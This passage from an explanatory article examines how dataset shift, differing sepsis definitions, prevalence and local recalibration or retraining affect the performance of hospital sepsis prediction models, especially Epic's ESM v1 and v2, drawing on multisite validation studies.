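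Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same. For example, after a hospital adopts a better treatment protocol, patients may arrive with the same symptoms and test results as before, but fewer of them deteriorate, so a model trained on the old outcomes will overestimate their risk.

These categories are cleaner than real life. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, argue that in health care several parts of P(X, Y) usually change together. They also point out that the same statistical change can have different causes that need different remedies, which may be part of the reason why general-purpose corrections have a poor record. (*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a study in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of hospital deaths across sites.)

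### Different records of the same patient

A model relies on patient records, and two hospitals can record identical patients differently. One hospital measures height and weight, while another asks patients to report them. Two nurses can give the same patient different scores on the Glasgow coma scale, a measure of consciousness. Finlayson and colleagues' supplement describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care whose performance suddenly deteriorated when the hospital replaced its data management software. The new software stored the same clinical measurements slightly differently, and the model worked again only after researchers modified its inputs.

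In one study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, the time of the order was more important to a predictive model than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests. Suppose doctors at the developer's hospital order a lactate test only when a patient looks ill. A model trained there will probably treat the order itself as a sign of danger. If another hospital tests lactate in every patient it admits, the order means very little, and the model will overestimate the risk for healthy patients. ESM v1 was exposed to this problem because its inputs included antibiotic orders, and hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe antibiotics.

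### Different definitions of sepsis

Hospitals can also differ in how they define the outcome a model predicts. Sepsis-3, for example, replaced the older Sepsis-2 definition's signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction, which changed who counted as a case. Payment rules can also affect which cases hospitals record. After the US Medicare agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately and reported mortality among these patients fell, most likely because hospitals began to record milder cases.

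*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* measured how much the definition alone affects a model's measured performance. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital health system, trained ESM v2 on local data using the Sepsis-3 definition. They then ran it silently on 198,494 hospital encounters over five and a half months in 2024 and checked its scores against three definitions. The PPVs below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

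| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model had its best AUROC on SEP-1, a definition it was not trained on, but its best PPV on Sepsis-3. An alert multiplied a patient's odds of having sepsis by about six under SEP-1 and about four under Sepsis-3, so it was more informative about SEP-1. But a larger share of alerts were false under SEP-1, mostly because fewer than half as many patients met that definition as met Sepsis-3.

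A developer could have reported 0.94 for this model and a hospital 0.85 using the same scores for the same patients. That 0.09 gap is about two-thirds of the difference between Epic's lowest figure for ESM v1 and Michigan's result. That dispute involved a different model and different definitions, so the comparison is only rough, but definitions could quite plausibly explain a good part of the disagreement.

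### How prevalence changes an alert

As the Bayesian Health example showed, an alert's PPV falls when sepsis is rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, ESM v2 had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.88 at Oregon Health & Science University. If 7% of patients had sepsis, an alert with that performance would produce 42 true alerts and 112 false ones per 1,000 patients, a PPV of 27%. If 2% had sepsis, it would produce 12 true alerts and 118 false ones, a PPV of 9%.

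The same result is quicker to calculate with odds. Dividing the sensitivity by the false alarm rate gives 0.60 / 0.12 = 5, so an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by five at both hospitals. The odds after an alert therefore depend on the odds before it, which were about 1 to 13 in the first hospital and 1 to 49 in the second.

The share of alerts that are correct drops by two-thirds, but staff might not notice this from the number of alerts, which falls only from 154 to 130 per 1,000 patients.

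The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, and at real hospitals they usually don't. MetroHealth, where 2.2% of patients had sepsis, should have had a PPV of about 10% by this reasoning. The real figure was 20%, because the specificity there was 0.96 and not 0.88. (The sites used different thresholds and locally tuned versions of the model, so this is not a comparison of identical alerts.)

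Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. A test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* explains that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in those who have it, since mild cases are easier to miss, and that specificity depends on what is wrong with everybody else. For example, a sepsis model is unlikely to flag the many emergency department patients with sprained ankles, but patients without sepsis on a cancer ward may well have a fever, a fast pulse and abnormal blood counts for other reasons.

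Length of stay probably contributes too, since patients who stay longer have more chances to set off a false alarm. The median patient at the University of Michigan received 93 scores from ESM v2, compared with 11 at MetroHealth.

The Mass General Brigham study found the same pattern inside a single health system. For predicting Sepsis-3 sepsis within eight hours of a score, the model's AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The overall AUROC of 0.89 was also high in large part because 68% of encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and they were easy to tell apart from the septic patients. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. A hospital that bought the model for its wards would therefore get a lower AUROC than 0.89, even if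 its patients were exactly like those in the study.

A model's inputs can be more useful in some parts of a hospital than in others. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that, at one institution, 95.1% of the clinical variables tested had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Statistical significance also depends on the number of patients, which may exaggerate the difference, but some measurements commonly used to diagnose sepsis, such as white cell counts, did not distinguish septic patients from others in particular departments.

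### One model at nine hospitals

The best evidence on how ESM v1's performance varied between sites comes from Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine networked hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. Hospitals could not refit ESM v1, so all nine used the same formula.

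The Epic sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72 across hospitals. It was lower at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Michigan Medicine's AUROC of 0.63 in the 2021 validation is in the middle of this range, so the hospital was not an unusually bad site for the model.

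Prevalence alone cannot explain these differences, because changing only the prevalence does not change the AUROC. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. This fits the results from emergency departments and intensive care at Mass General Brigham. It also fits Wong and colleagues' study of ESM v2, where the two sites that consisted only of a large academic centre had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.85, while the other two had 0.90 and 0.92.

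The link between sepsis rates and the model's performance is loose, though. In the figures Patel and colleagues obtained for each hospital, the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56, and the two with the least sepsis (4.0% and 4.8%) both had 0.72. The five in between show no clear order. For example, the AUROC was 0.60 at a hospital with 6.5% sepsis and 0.70 at one with 8.2%. Much of the pattern therefore comes from the two hospitals with the most sepsis. Nine sites are also too few to separate the effect of sepsis rates from that of cancer or other illness, because these tend to occur together at large referral centres. A hospital could not have used its sepsis rate to predict accurately how well ESM v1 would work.

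Lyons and colleagues concluded that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. That is reasonable if the aim is to rank patients correctly, but low prevalence also lowers the PPV. In Wong and colleagues' study, Oregon had a lower AUROC than MetroHealth but a higher PPV (26% versus 20%), because sepsis was about three times as common there.

### When conditions change at the same hospital

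A model can also fail when the patients at a single hospital change over time. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan switched off its ESM v1 alerts because nurses were reporting too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a case of dataset shift. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, so a fever that would once have pointed to a bacterial infection was now often a symptom of a virus. The hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by one of the letter's authors, decided to stop using the model.

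Alert counts from other hospitals support the nurses. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case in four health systems. It used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The number of inpatients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

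Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so healthier patients were missing from the wards, but their absence can explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced 953 alerts a day, or 14%. The other 410 alerts must have come from patients who were sicker than usual or ill in a different way.

The extra alerts were not necessarily wrong. Finlayson and colleagues call Michigan's alerts spurious, but the 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, and it notes that some of the increase could reflect patients who really were in danger. It also says that even accurate alerts might not have helped, because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis. Nurses faced much the same practical problem whether or not the alerts were accurate.

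Most changes are slower, and some do little damage. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008 to 2010. That loss is noticeable but not severe after nearly a decade. The Mass General Brigham researchers found no drift during the five and a half months they studied.

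### What monitoring can miss

Software can monitor for dataset shift, and the easiest kind to run uses only the model's inputs and scores. The hospital has these immediately, whereas someone has to establish later which patients really had sepsis. This software can detect a change in the mix of patients, a change in the distribution of scores or growing disagreement between models, but it cannot detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, P(Y | X), if the distribution of inputs, P(X), stays the same.

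Suppose 100 patients a week have a certain combination of fever, pulse and laboratory results, and 30 of them have sepsis. A few months later, there are still 100 such patients a week, but a virus is causing most of the fevers and only 10 have sepsis. The model's inputs are the same in both periods, and so are its scores, so the hospital can't tell from the inputs or scores alone that the alerts have become much less reliable.

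Experiments support this. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a monitor of this kind, for models that make predictions from tables of data, by artificially changing the relationship between inputs and outcomes in ten datasets. In nine of them, the monitor did no better than it had with no shift (its AUROC for detecting the change moved by 0.03 at most), while the models' accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. The monitor did detect some changes in prevalence that barely affected accuracy. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) got the same result outside medicine, where none of its indicators moved. These deliberately pure and extreme cases demonstrate the limit, but they don't show how often a hospital will run into it. The 2020 shift, by contrast, was visible because the number of alerts changed too.

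Prevalence is a partial exception. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that a method called black box shift estimation can estimate the size of a prevalence shift without outcome labels. In the simplest case it runs the earlier calculation backwards. If q is the share of patients with an alert, then

p = (q − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

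If a model has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.88, an alert rate of 15.4% implies that 7% of patients have sepsis, and a rate of 13.0% implies 2%. But estimating the share of patients with sepsis this way works only if septic and non-septic patients look the same as before. Staff using this method in April 2020 would have attributed the surge in alerts to a surge in sepsis, and might have concluded that the model was working properly.

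Unlike any such monitor, the nurses at Michigan could see the patients as well as the scores. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that clinicians report when a model's predictions stop matching their own judgement. This works better for false alarms than for missed cases, because clinicians have no reason to question the model when it raises no alert. To count missed cases, a hospital needs to check the outcomes of patients the model did not flag.

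### What this means for intended use

A statement of intended use mainly covers things that a hospital can control, such as which patients to score, who reads the alert and what they use it for. Even if a hospital follows the statement, its sepsis rate may change or a new virus may arrive, and either can affect how well the model works. ESM v1 was moderately useful at some of the nine hospitals that Lyons and colleagues studied and nearly useless at others, even though "adult inpatients" accurately describes the patients at all of them.

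A hospital can therefore follow every instruction and still use a model under conditions the developer never tested. Michigan's use of ESM v1 fit the model's intended purpose as well in April 2020 as it had in February, so leaving the alerts on would not have overridden the developer's intended use. A hospital should check whether the developer's evidence of safety still applies to its patients before it rejects an override because it would lose that evidence.

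## Does adapting a model to the hospital make it work better?

Adapting a model to a hospital's own patients usually helps, but how much it helps depends on what was wrong with the model. If staff are getting too many alerts, a new threshold may be enough. If the model's inputs mean something different locally, the hospital may need to retrain or replace the model. ESM v2, which Epic lets hospitals retrain, has done much better than ESM v1, though most of the improvement probably comes from Epic's redesign rather than local tuning.

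### From a new threshold to a new model

The least invasive change is to move the model's threshold, which trades missed cases against false alarms without changing the scores. *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) tested this with models that screen emergency patients for COVID-19 at four NHS hospital trusts in the UK. The target was to catch 85% of cases. At one trust, models imported from the other trusts caught 71% on average, and 88% after the researchers reset the thresholds using local data. The average AUROC was 0.86 before and after the change.

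A hospital can also correct the predicted risks for a different prevalence. Let p be the predicted risk for a patient, d the share of patients with the condition in the developer's data, and h the share at the hospital. The corrected risk p′ is given by

logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(h) − logit(d)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The last two terms are the same for every patient. In a logistic regression they only change the intercept, the constant in the model's formula, so statisticians call this an intercept correction. It multiplies everybody's odds by the same number. In an example from *Minding non-collapsibility of odds ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (2021), 25% of the developer's patients had the condition, compared with 20% of the new hospital's. The odds are 1/3 and 1/4, so the multiplier is 3/4, and a predicted risk of 50% becomes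 43%.

The formula is exact if the two places differ only in prevalence. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a tool for predicting antibiotic resistance that relies on this assumption. An outside hospital can enter its own resistance rate, and the tool adjusts its predictions without retraining.

A hospital that doesn't know d can search for the constant that makes the average corrected risk equal the rate it observes, as in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026). This requires a sample of local patients whose outcomes are already known. It works better than using the ratio of the observed rate's odds to the average predicted risk's odds, which corrects too little. Suppose half the patients have a predicted risk of 10% and the other half 90%, for an average of 50%, but only 25% turn out to have the condition. The ratio of the odds is 1/3. Multiplying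 each patient's odds by 1/3 gives risks of 3.6% and 75%, which still average 39%.

Adding a constant can't repair a model whose predictions are too extreme, with high risks that are too high and low risks that are too low. This is common in models fitted too closely to their original data. Logistic recalibration adjusts the slope as well as the intercept:

logit(p′) = a + c × logit(p)

The hospital estimates a and c from its own patients. If a is 0 and c is 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75% and a risk of 10% becomes 25%. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains that this keeps the patients in the same order of risk, so the AUROC does not change. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020) advises against recalibrating a model whose errors are erratic or differ from sample to sample, because they have no stable pattern to correct.

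To change how the model ranks patients, a hospital has to refit it, which means estimating new weights for the inputs from local data. Refitting is appropriate when an input means something different locally, as a lactate order does at a hospital that tests everyone. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that simpler updates work poorly in such cases.

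Refitting can also do very little to improve a model. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* took a model that predicts complications after lung surgery and updated it for Chinese patients. Its AUROC was about 0.695 before and after recalibration and 0.703 after refitting (confidence interval 0.644 to 0.762). Some of the new weights are also hard to believe. For example, opening the chest raised a patient's predicted risk in the original model but lowered it in the refitted one.

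*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes updates to a model for early pregnancies whose location is unknown. Recalibration achieved most of the improvement. In the geographical test, the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted risks and outcomes, so lower is better) fell from 0.286 to 0.267 with recalibration, to 0.266 with refitting, and to 0.262 with refitting and an added hormone measurement. Vergouwe (2017) warns that refitting on a small sample can make predictions worse than the original model's. In *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004) recommend extensive changes only for hospitals with relatively large samples.

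The most invasive option is a new model, for which the hospital chooses the inputs, the algorithm and the definition of the condition.

| Method | What it can repair | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Too many false alarms or too many missed cases, one at the expense of the other | None |
| Intercept correction | Risks that are too high or too low on average | None |
| Slope and intercept | Risks that are also too extreme, or too close to the average | None |
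| Refitting | Inputs that mean something different locally | Can rise or fall |
| New model | Missing local inputs, an unsuitable algorithm or the wrong definition of the condition | Can rise or fall |

### ESM v2 after local tuning

Wong and colleagues tested ESM v2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own historical data. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for ESM v1 on the same patients. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, its PPV was 13% to 26%, about twice that of ESM v1. The bottom row of the table is calculated from the study's figures.

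| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share caught if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 would have suited none of these sites if the aim was to catch 60% of cases. It would have missed more than 40% at Michigan, while at Emory and MetroHealth it would have caught more than 60% but raised more false alarms than the scores in the table. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* shows that the best threshold can also differ within one health system. At Mass General Brigham, the score that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all encounters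 and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before they had a valid score, because Epic's rule bars the use of first-hour scores without a blood count. The 60% sensitivity therefore applies only to the remaining patients. The share of all septic patients that the alert will catch in advance is probably closer to the figure in the bottom row. The researchers also removed these patients from the results for ESM v1, which has no such rule. That kept the comparison consistent, but it may favour ESM v2, since ESM v1 could have flagged some of them.

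A hospital could reduce this gap by drawing and processing blood samples faster, without changing the model. Wong and colleagues point out that health systems differ in how reliably they get a blood count within an hour, which depends on patient numbers, staff routines and access to a laboratory.

ESM v2's alerts were live during the study, so they could have helped create the cases they were credited with predicting, as could ESM v1's alerts in the Houston study. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

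### How much of the improvement came from tuning?

These results don't show that local tuning made the difference, because Epic also changed the model in other ways. For ESM v2, it revised the inputs, trained the model on sepsis cases defined by Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes, and replaced logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees. The four-system study had no untuned version for comparison, so Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how well the model works without tuning.

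Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local tuning, which Epic calls the global model, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine. Its AUROC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned versions and above ESM v1's best result in the four-system study. At Epic's threshold of 25, it had a sensitivity of 62% and a PPV of 14.5%. In Epic's tests at the three health systems that supplied the training data, the PPV was 14% to 20% at a sensitivity of 60%. The global model therefore did about as well at a new health system as Epic had reported, which ESM v1 rarely did.

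The closest comparison to Tufts is Mass General Brigham, which is also centred on Boston and had a similar sepsis rate (2.9% of encounters, compared with 3.3%). Its tuned model had an AUROC of 0.89 and, when set to catch 60% of cases, a PPV of 20%. That is four false alarms for each true one, compared with six at Tufts. If tuning explains the whole difference, it is worth doing, though it adds only 0.03 to the AUROC.

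The true effect could be smaller. For septic patients, Tuttle and colleagues counted only scores from the last eight hours before onset, while the Mass General Brigham researchers used the highest score at any time before onset, which makes a high score more likely. The two studies also measured organ dysfunction differently. To settle the question, a hospital would have to run the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients without showing clinicians the scores, which none of these studies did.

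Another reason to credit the redesign is that retraining on local data would not have fixed one cause of ESM v1's poor early warnings, which was that clinicians' own orders fed into the score. The retrained model would have learned each hospital's ordering habits instead. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, ESM v2 still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. Some dependence on clinicians' behaviour may remain, though, because at Mass General Brigham the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

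Some problems also remained after tuning. The Mass General Brigham researchers describe their locally trained model as poorly calibrated, and its PPV stayed below 50% at every threshold.

### Results per patient and per prediction

Another pair of figures measures two different things, so the large gap between them doesn't show that tuning is far more effective than this. When researchers judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.84 for the tuned model at Mass General Brigham and 0.62 for the untuned one at Tufts.

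Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the hospital stay, starting two hours after admission, and averaged them. The Mass General Brigham figure appears to pool predictions from all times. Sepsis is most common early in a stay (72% of the Tufts cases began within 12 hours), when scores are also highest. A model can therefore raise its pooled AUROC by scoring a newly arrived patient above one who has been stable on a ward for three days. An hour-by-hour AUROC compares patients at the same point in their stay, who are harder to tell apart.

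The Tufts model also did much better when measured per patient than per prediction. Suppose a patient's score reaches 40 in hour 3, falls, then rises to 30 in hour 45, and sepsis begins in hour 50. The per-patient analysis uses only the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it records a success. The per-prediction analysis also counts the early alert, as a false alarm. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of only 4.7 hours, so they had few chances to trigger a false alarm in the per-patient analysis. Per prediction, the PPV was only about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

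A hospital should use the measure that matches how it responds to alerts. If the first alert puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, the results per patient are more relevant. If every alert interrupts a nurse, the results per prediction are closer to what the nurse will experience.

### Imported and locally trained models

Studies of other conditions have compared imported and locally trained models on the same patients, which the ESM v2 studies could not do. Four such comparisons gave very different results.

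| Prediction | AUROC of imported models | AUROC of locally trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Admission from the emergency department | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Acute kidney injury within 24 hours | 0.66 to 0.81 | 0.83 to 0.89 |
| Children's need for intensive care | 0.49 to 0.55 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| COVID-19 screening | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.88 to 0.90 |

The figures on emergency admission come from *Prediction across healthcare settings* (Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2021), which studied 288,962 visits to two children's hospitals and a general hospital. The models relied heavily on local habits. In the researchers' earlier work, a calcium test strongly predicted admission at one hospital because staff there ordered it as part of a standard set of tests for sicker patients. At another hospital, having a recorded height predicted admission because staff measured height almost exclusively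 in patients who needed chemotherapy or had a severe eating disorder.

A single model trained on pooled data from all three hospitals did as well as the three local models. The benefit therefore came from including local data, and a hospital could get it by contributing data to the developer's next version. Barak-Corren and colleagues also took the 20 most useful inputs from one hospital and retrained on them at another. The resulting model, which they call "calibrated" although it was refitted, had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.92.

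Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, built their model at one American health system and tested it at five others. At most of them, the model did worse than a version refitted on local data. The researchers attribute this to differences in which risk factors mattered at each site. The sites also recorded different variables. Of the 38,920 at the original system, only 1,933 were available at all six.

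The most dramatic result comes from children's intensive care. In *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, Patel, Trujillo-Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested models on 29,037 admissions at Children's National Hospital in Washington. The models had an AUROC of about 0.95 in data from many institutions but did no better than chance at this hospital. Retraining with the same variables and methods restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The researchers suspect the drop came from differences in how hospitals use intensive care, such as which drugs they give only in those units. That may be right, but the drop is so large that a mismatch between the hospital's data and the inputs the models expected is also plausible. If so, fixing the inputs might have restored the accuracy without retraining.

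For COVID-19 screening, local training made little difference. At the smallest of the four trusts, which had only 1,177 patients in the data, the locally trained model had an AUROC of 0.90, while the imported models averaged 0.92 without any changes. The confidence intervals are wide, but the result is consistent with a small hospital having too few patients to train a good model of its own. Some sepsis models also perform well at other hospitals. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) report that Duke Health's Sepsis Watch had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.96 at four sites of another health system, Summa Health.

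These studies may overstate the lasting benefit of local training. Barak-Corren and colleagues, for example, trained and tested each local model on visits from the same year, so the model could rely on hospital practices that might later change.

Methods that try to correct for dataset shift with less local data have improved performance less. Yang and colleagues used transfer learning, continuing an imported model's training on local patients, which raised the average AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. In *AutoAdapt*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave several methods the same 64 local patients for each of six prediction tasks in intensive care. Their own method had an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the best existing method. They conclude that no single adaptation strategy works for every task.

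Removing unstable inputs can also make a model perform worse. Developers sometimes discard information about when staff ordered tests, because ordering habits differ between hospitals. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* trained models on patients admitted to intensive care on weekdays and tested them on patients admitted at weekends. Models that ignored the timing of tests did worse than one that modelled it explicitly.

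### Changing the response to an alert

A hospital can also adapt what staff do after an alert instead of changing the software. Stanford Hospital did this with the EDI, and Gallo, Shieh and colleagues evaluated the results in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024). The hospital had set its alert threshold at 65 based on a test of the score in 6,232 of its own patients. At that threshold, about 20% of alerts were correct, and the alerts caught about 20% of deteriorations.

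The alert is not impressive, so the response to it mattered a lot. In the huddle after each alert, the nurse and the physician went through a checklist of possible causes but did not have to take any particular action. According to *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the designers fitted the programme to the way staff already worked. Physicians moved between many units and read records on mobile devices, while nurses mostly stayed in one unit.

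Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest score was just below 65, the threshold that triggered the response, with patients whose highest score was at or just above it. The two groups should otherwise be much alike. Among about 950 patients within seven points of the threshold, the programme reduced escalations (calls to the rapid response team, transfers to intensive care or cardiac arrests) by an estimated 10.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1. The same comparison before the programme began found no significant difference, which supports the result.

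The evidence is still fairly fragile. The confidence interval included zero when the researchers compared patients more than nine points either side of the threshold. They found no significant effect on deaths (an estimated reduction of 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from a reduction of 6.4 to an increase of 5.6). Some of the fall in escalations might also have happened only because staff who were already discussing a patient saw less need to call the rapid response team. But the estimated fall was largest for transfers to intensive care (7.5 percentage points, not significant by itself), so this is probably not the whole explanation.

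Like the MetroHealth trial, the study tested the model and the response together, so it cannot separate their effects. But it suggests that a hospital may do better to spend its time working on the response than trying to improve the model.

### Adapting with the developer's help

Epic encourages hospitals to adapt its models. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* says that predictive models "require analysis and tuning to work properly in your clinical context", and Epic supplies a tool for checking the sepsis model on local patients. Epic also limits how far hospitals can tune ESM v2. At Mass General Brigham, Epic fixed the model's structure, inputs and training settings, while the hospital matched the inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters. Such tuning is configuration, so the good results for tuned versions of ESM v2 are evidence for following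 the developer's procedure, not for overriding it.

The comparisons of imported and locally trained models don't provide much evidence for overrides either. In all four, the researchers who did the local training had also built the original model, so they had its code and knew how to prepare the data. A hospital often can't change a proprietary model's weights, even if, like ESM v1's customers, it can see them. Without the developer's help, it can move the threshold or rescale the risks, but neither will improve a poor ranking of patients. The largest gains in these studies came from retraining, which is the change a hospital is least able to make by itself.

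## How can local adaptation make a model less safe?

A hospital usually judges an adaptation by how well the new predictions match its own records. A model can match those records better and yet become less safe, because the records may be faulty, cover too few patients, or reflect treatment that the model's alerts prompted.

### Recalibrating before finding the cause

Suppose a sepsis model predicts a 20% risk for a group of patients, but the hospital's records show that only 10% of them had sepsis. Rescaling the predictions is the right response if sepsis is less common in that group than predicted, but the records could be wrong. Sepsis-3 counts usually depend on orders for cultures and antibiotics, so if staff are slower to test patients who don't speak English, the records will understate sepsis among them. Rescaling that group's scores would then reduce alerts for patients in whom staff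 already tend to miss sepsis.

Local adaptation can also make correct scores wrong when some inputs are faulty. Suppose one ward sends temperatures in Fahrenheit to a model that expects Celsius. That ward's patients get scores that are far too high, which raises the average predicted risk for the whole hospital. An intercept correction fixes the average by lowering every patient's score, including the correct scores on other wards.

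*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) objects to mathematically adjusting a miscalibrated model without considering why it is miscalibrated. One of its examples is the Framingham model of heart disease, which researchers developed on a mostly white population and later recalibrated for several other ethnic groups, often without discussing why its predictions were off. Changing the intercept for one ethnic group is equivalent to adding a coefficient for race, which medical researchers generally frown on unless there is a strong causal reason.

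Swaminathan and colleagues argue mainly through a thought experiment. Hospital A builds a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated, because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently, and recalibrates it. They consider five versions of this case and expect outright harm in two. In one, B's methods are unusual, so its recalibrated model would be wrong for most other hospitals. In the other, B is about to adopt A's methods, so the recalibrated model will soon be wrong for B too.

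Only the second version harms B's own patients. In the other four, the recalibrated model suits B as long as its pathologists keep working the same way. The thought experiment is therefore a better argument against spreading a recalibrated model to other hospitals than against using one locally. A hospital that adapts a model only for itself should worry more about faulty records and changes in its own practice.

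Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once a team has investigated why the model's predictions are off, and they think even a partial explanation is useful. One model for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, was developed in a community population and underestimated the risk for stroke patients at an academic hospital. Those patients really were at higher risk, so raising the predictions makes sense. A prostate cancer model, by contrast, came from a study that asked every participant about family history, while ordinary medical records tend to mention only striking cases, such as a close relative who died young. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in a hospital's records than it did in the study, and the hospital needs a new weight for that input.

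The advice to find the cause first rests on reasoning and on examples like these, not on a comparison of patient outcomes. There is also evidence for routine recalibration. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) found that frequent recalibration beat the other strategies it tested. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes a study in which researchers monitored a kidney injury model for six years and updated it only when a test showed a need. One retraining and two recalibrations kept it better calibrated than the original, which overpredicted risk. But these studies measure success against recorded outcomes, so they can't detect faults in the records. The 2021 comparison predicted deaths, which hospitals record reliably. Routine recalibration is riskier for sepsis, because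 the record depends on what clinicians chose to order.

### Too few patients

A small hospital can adjust a model badly even with perfect records. If 3% of patients have sepsis, a hospital with 900 patients should expect 27 cases, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 17 to 37. An intercept correction based on those cases could leave the predicted risks more than a third too low or too high.

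In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) studied this problem at an academic centre and two rural satellite hospitals in Tennessee. All three use the LACE+ index, which predicts whether a patient will die or have an unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. The researchers calculated how many admissions each hospital would need for logistic recalibration and compared this with its average annual admissions.

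| Hospital | Admissions needed | Admissions available | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban academic centre | 14,244 | 42,303 | 0.63 |
| Larger rural hospital | 16,461 | 3,187 | 0.68 |
| Smaller rural hospital | 15,299 | 905 | 0.56 |

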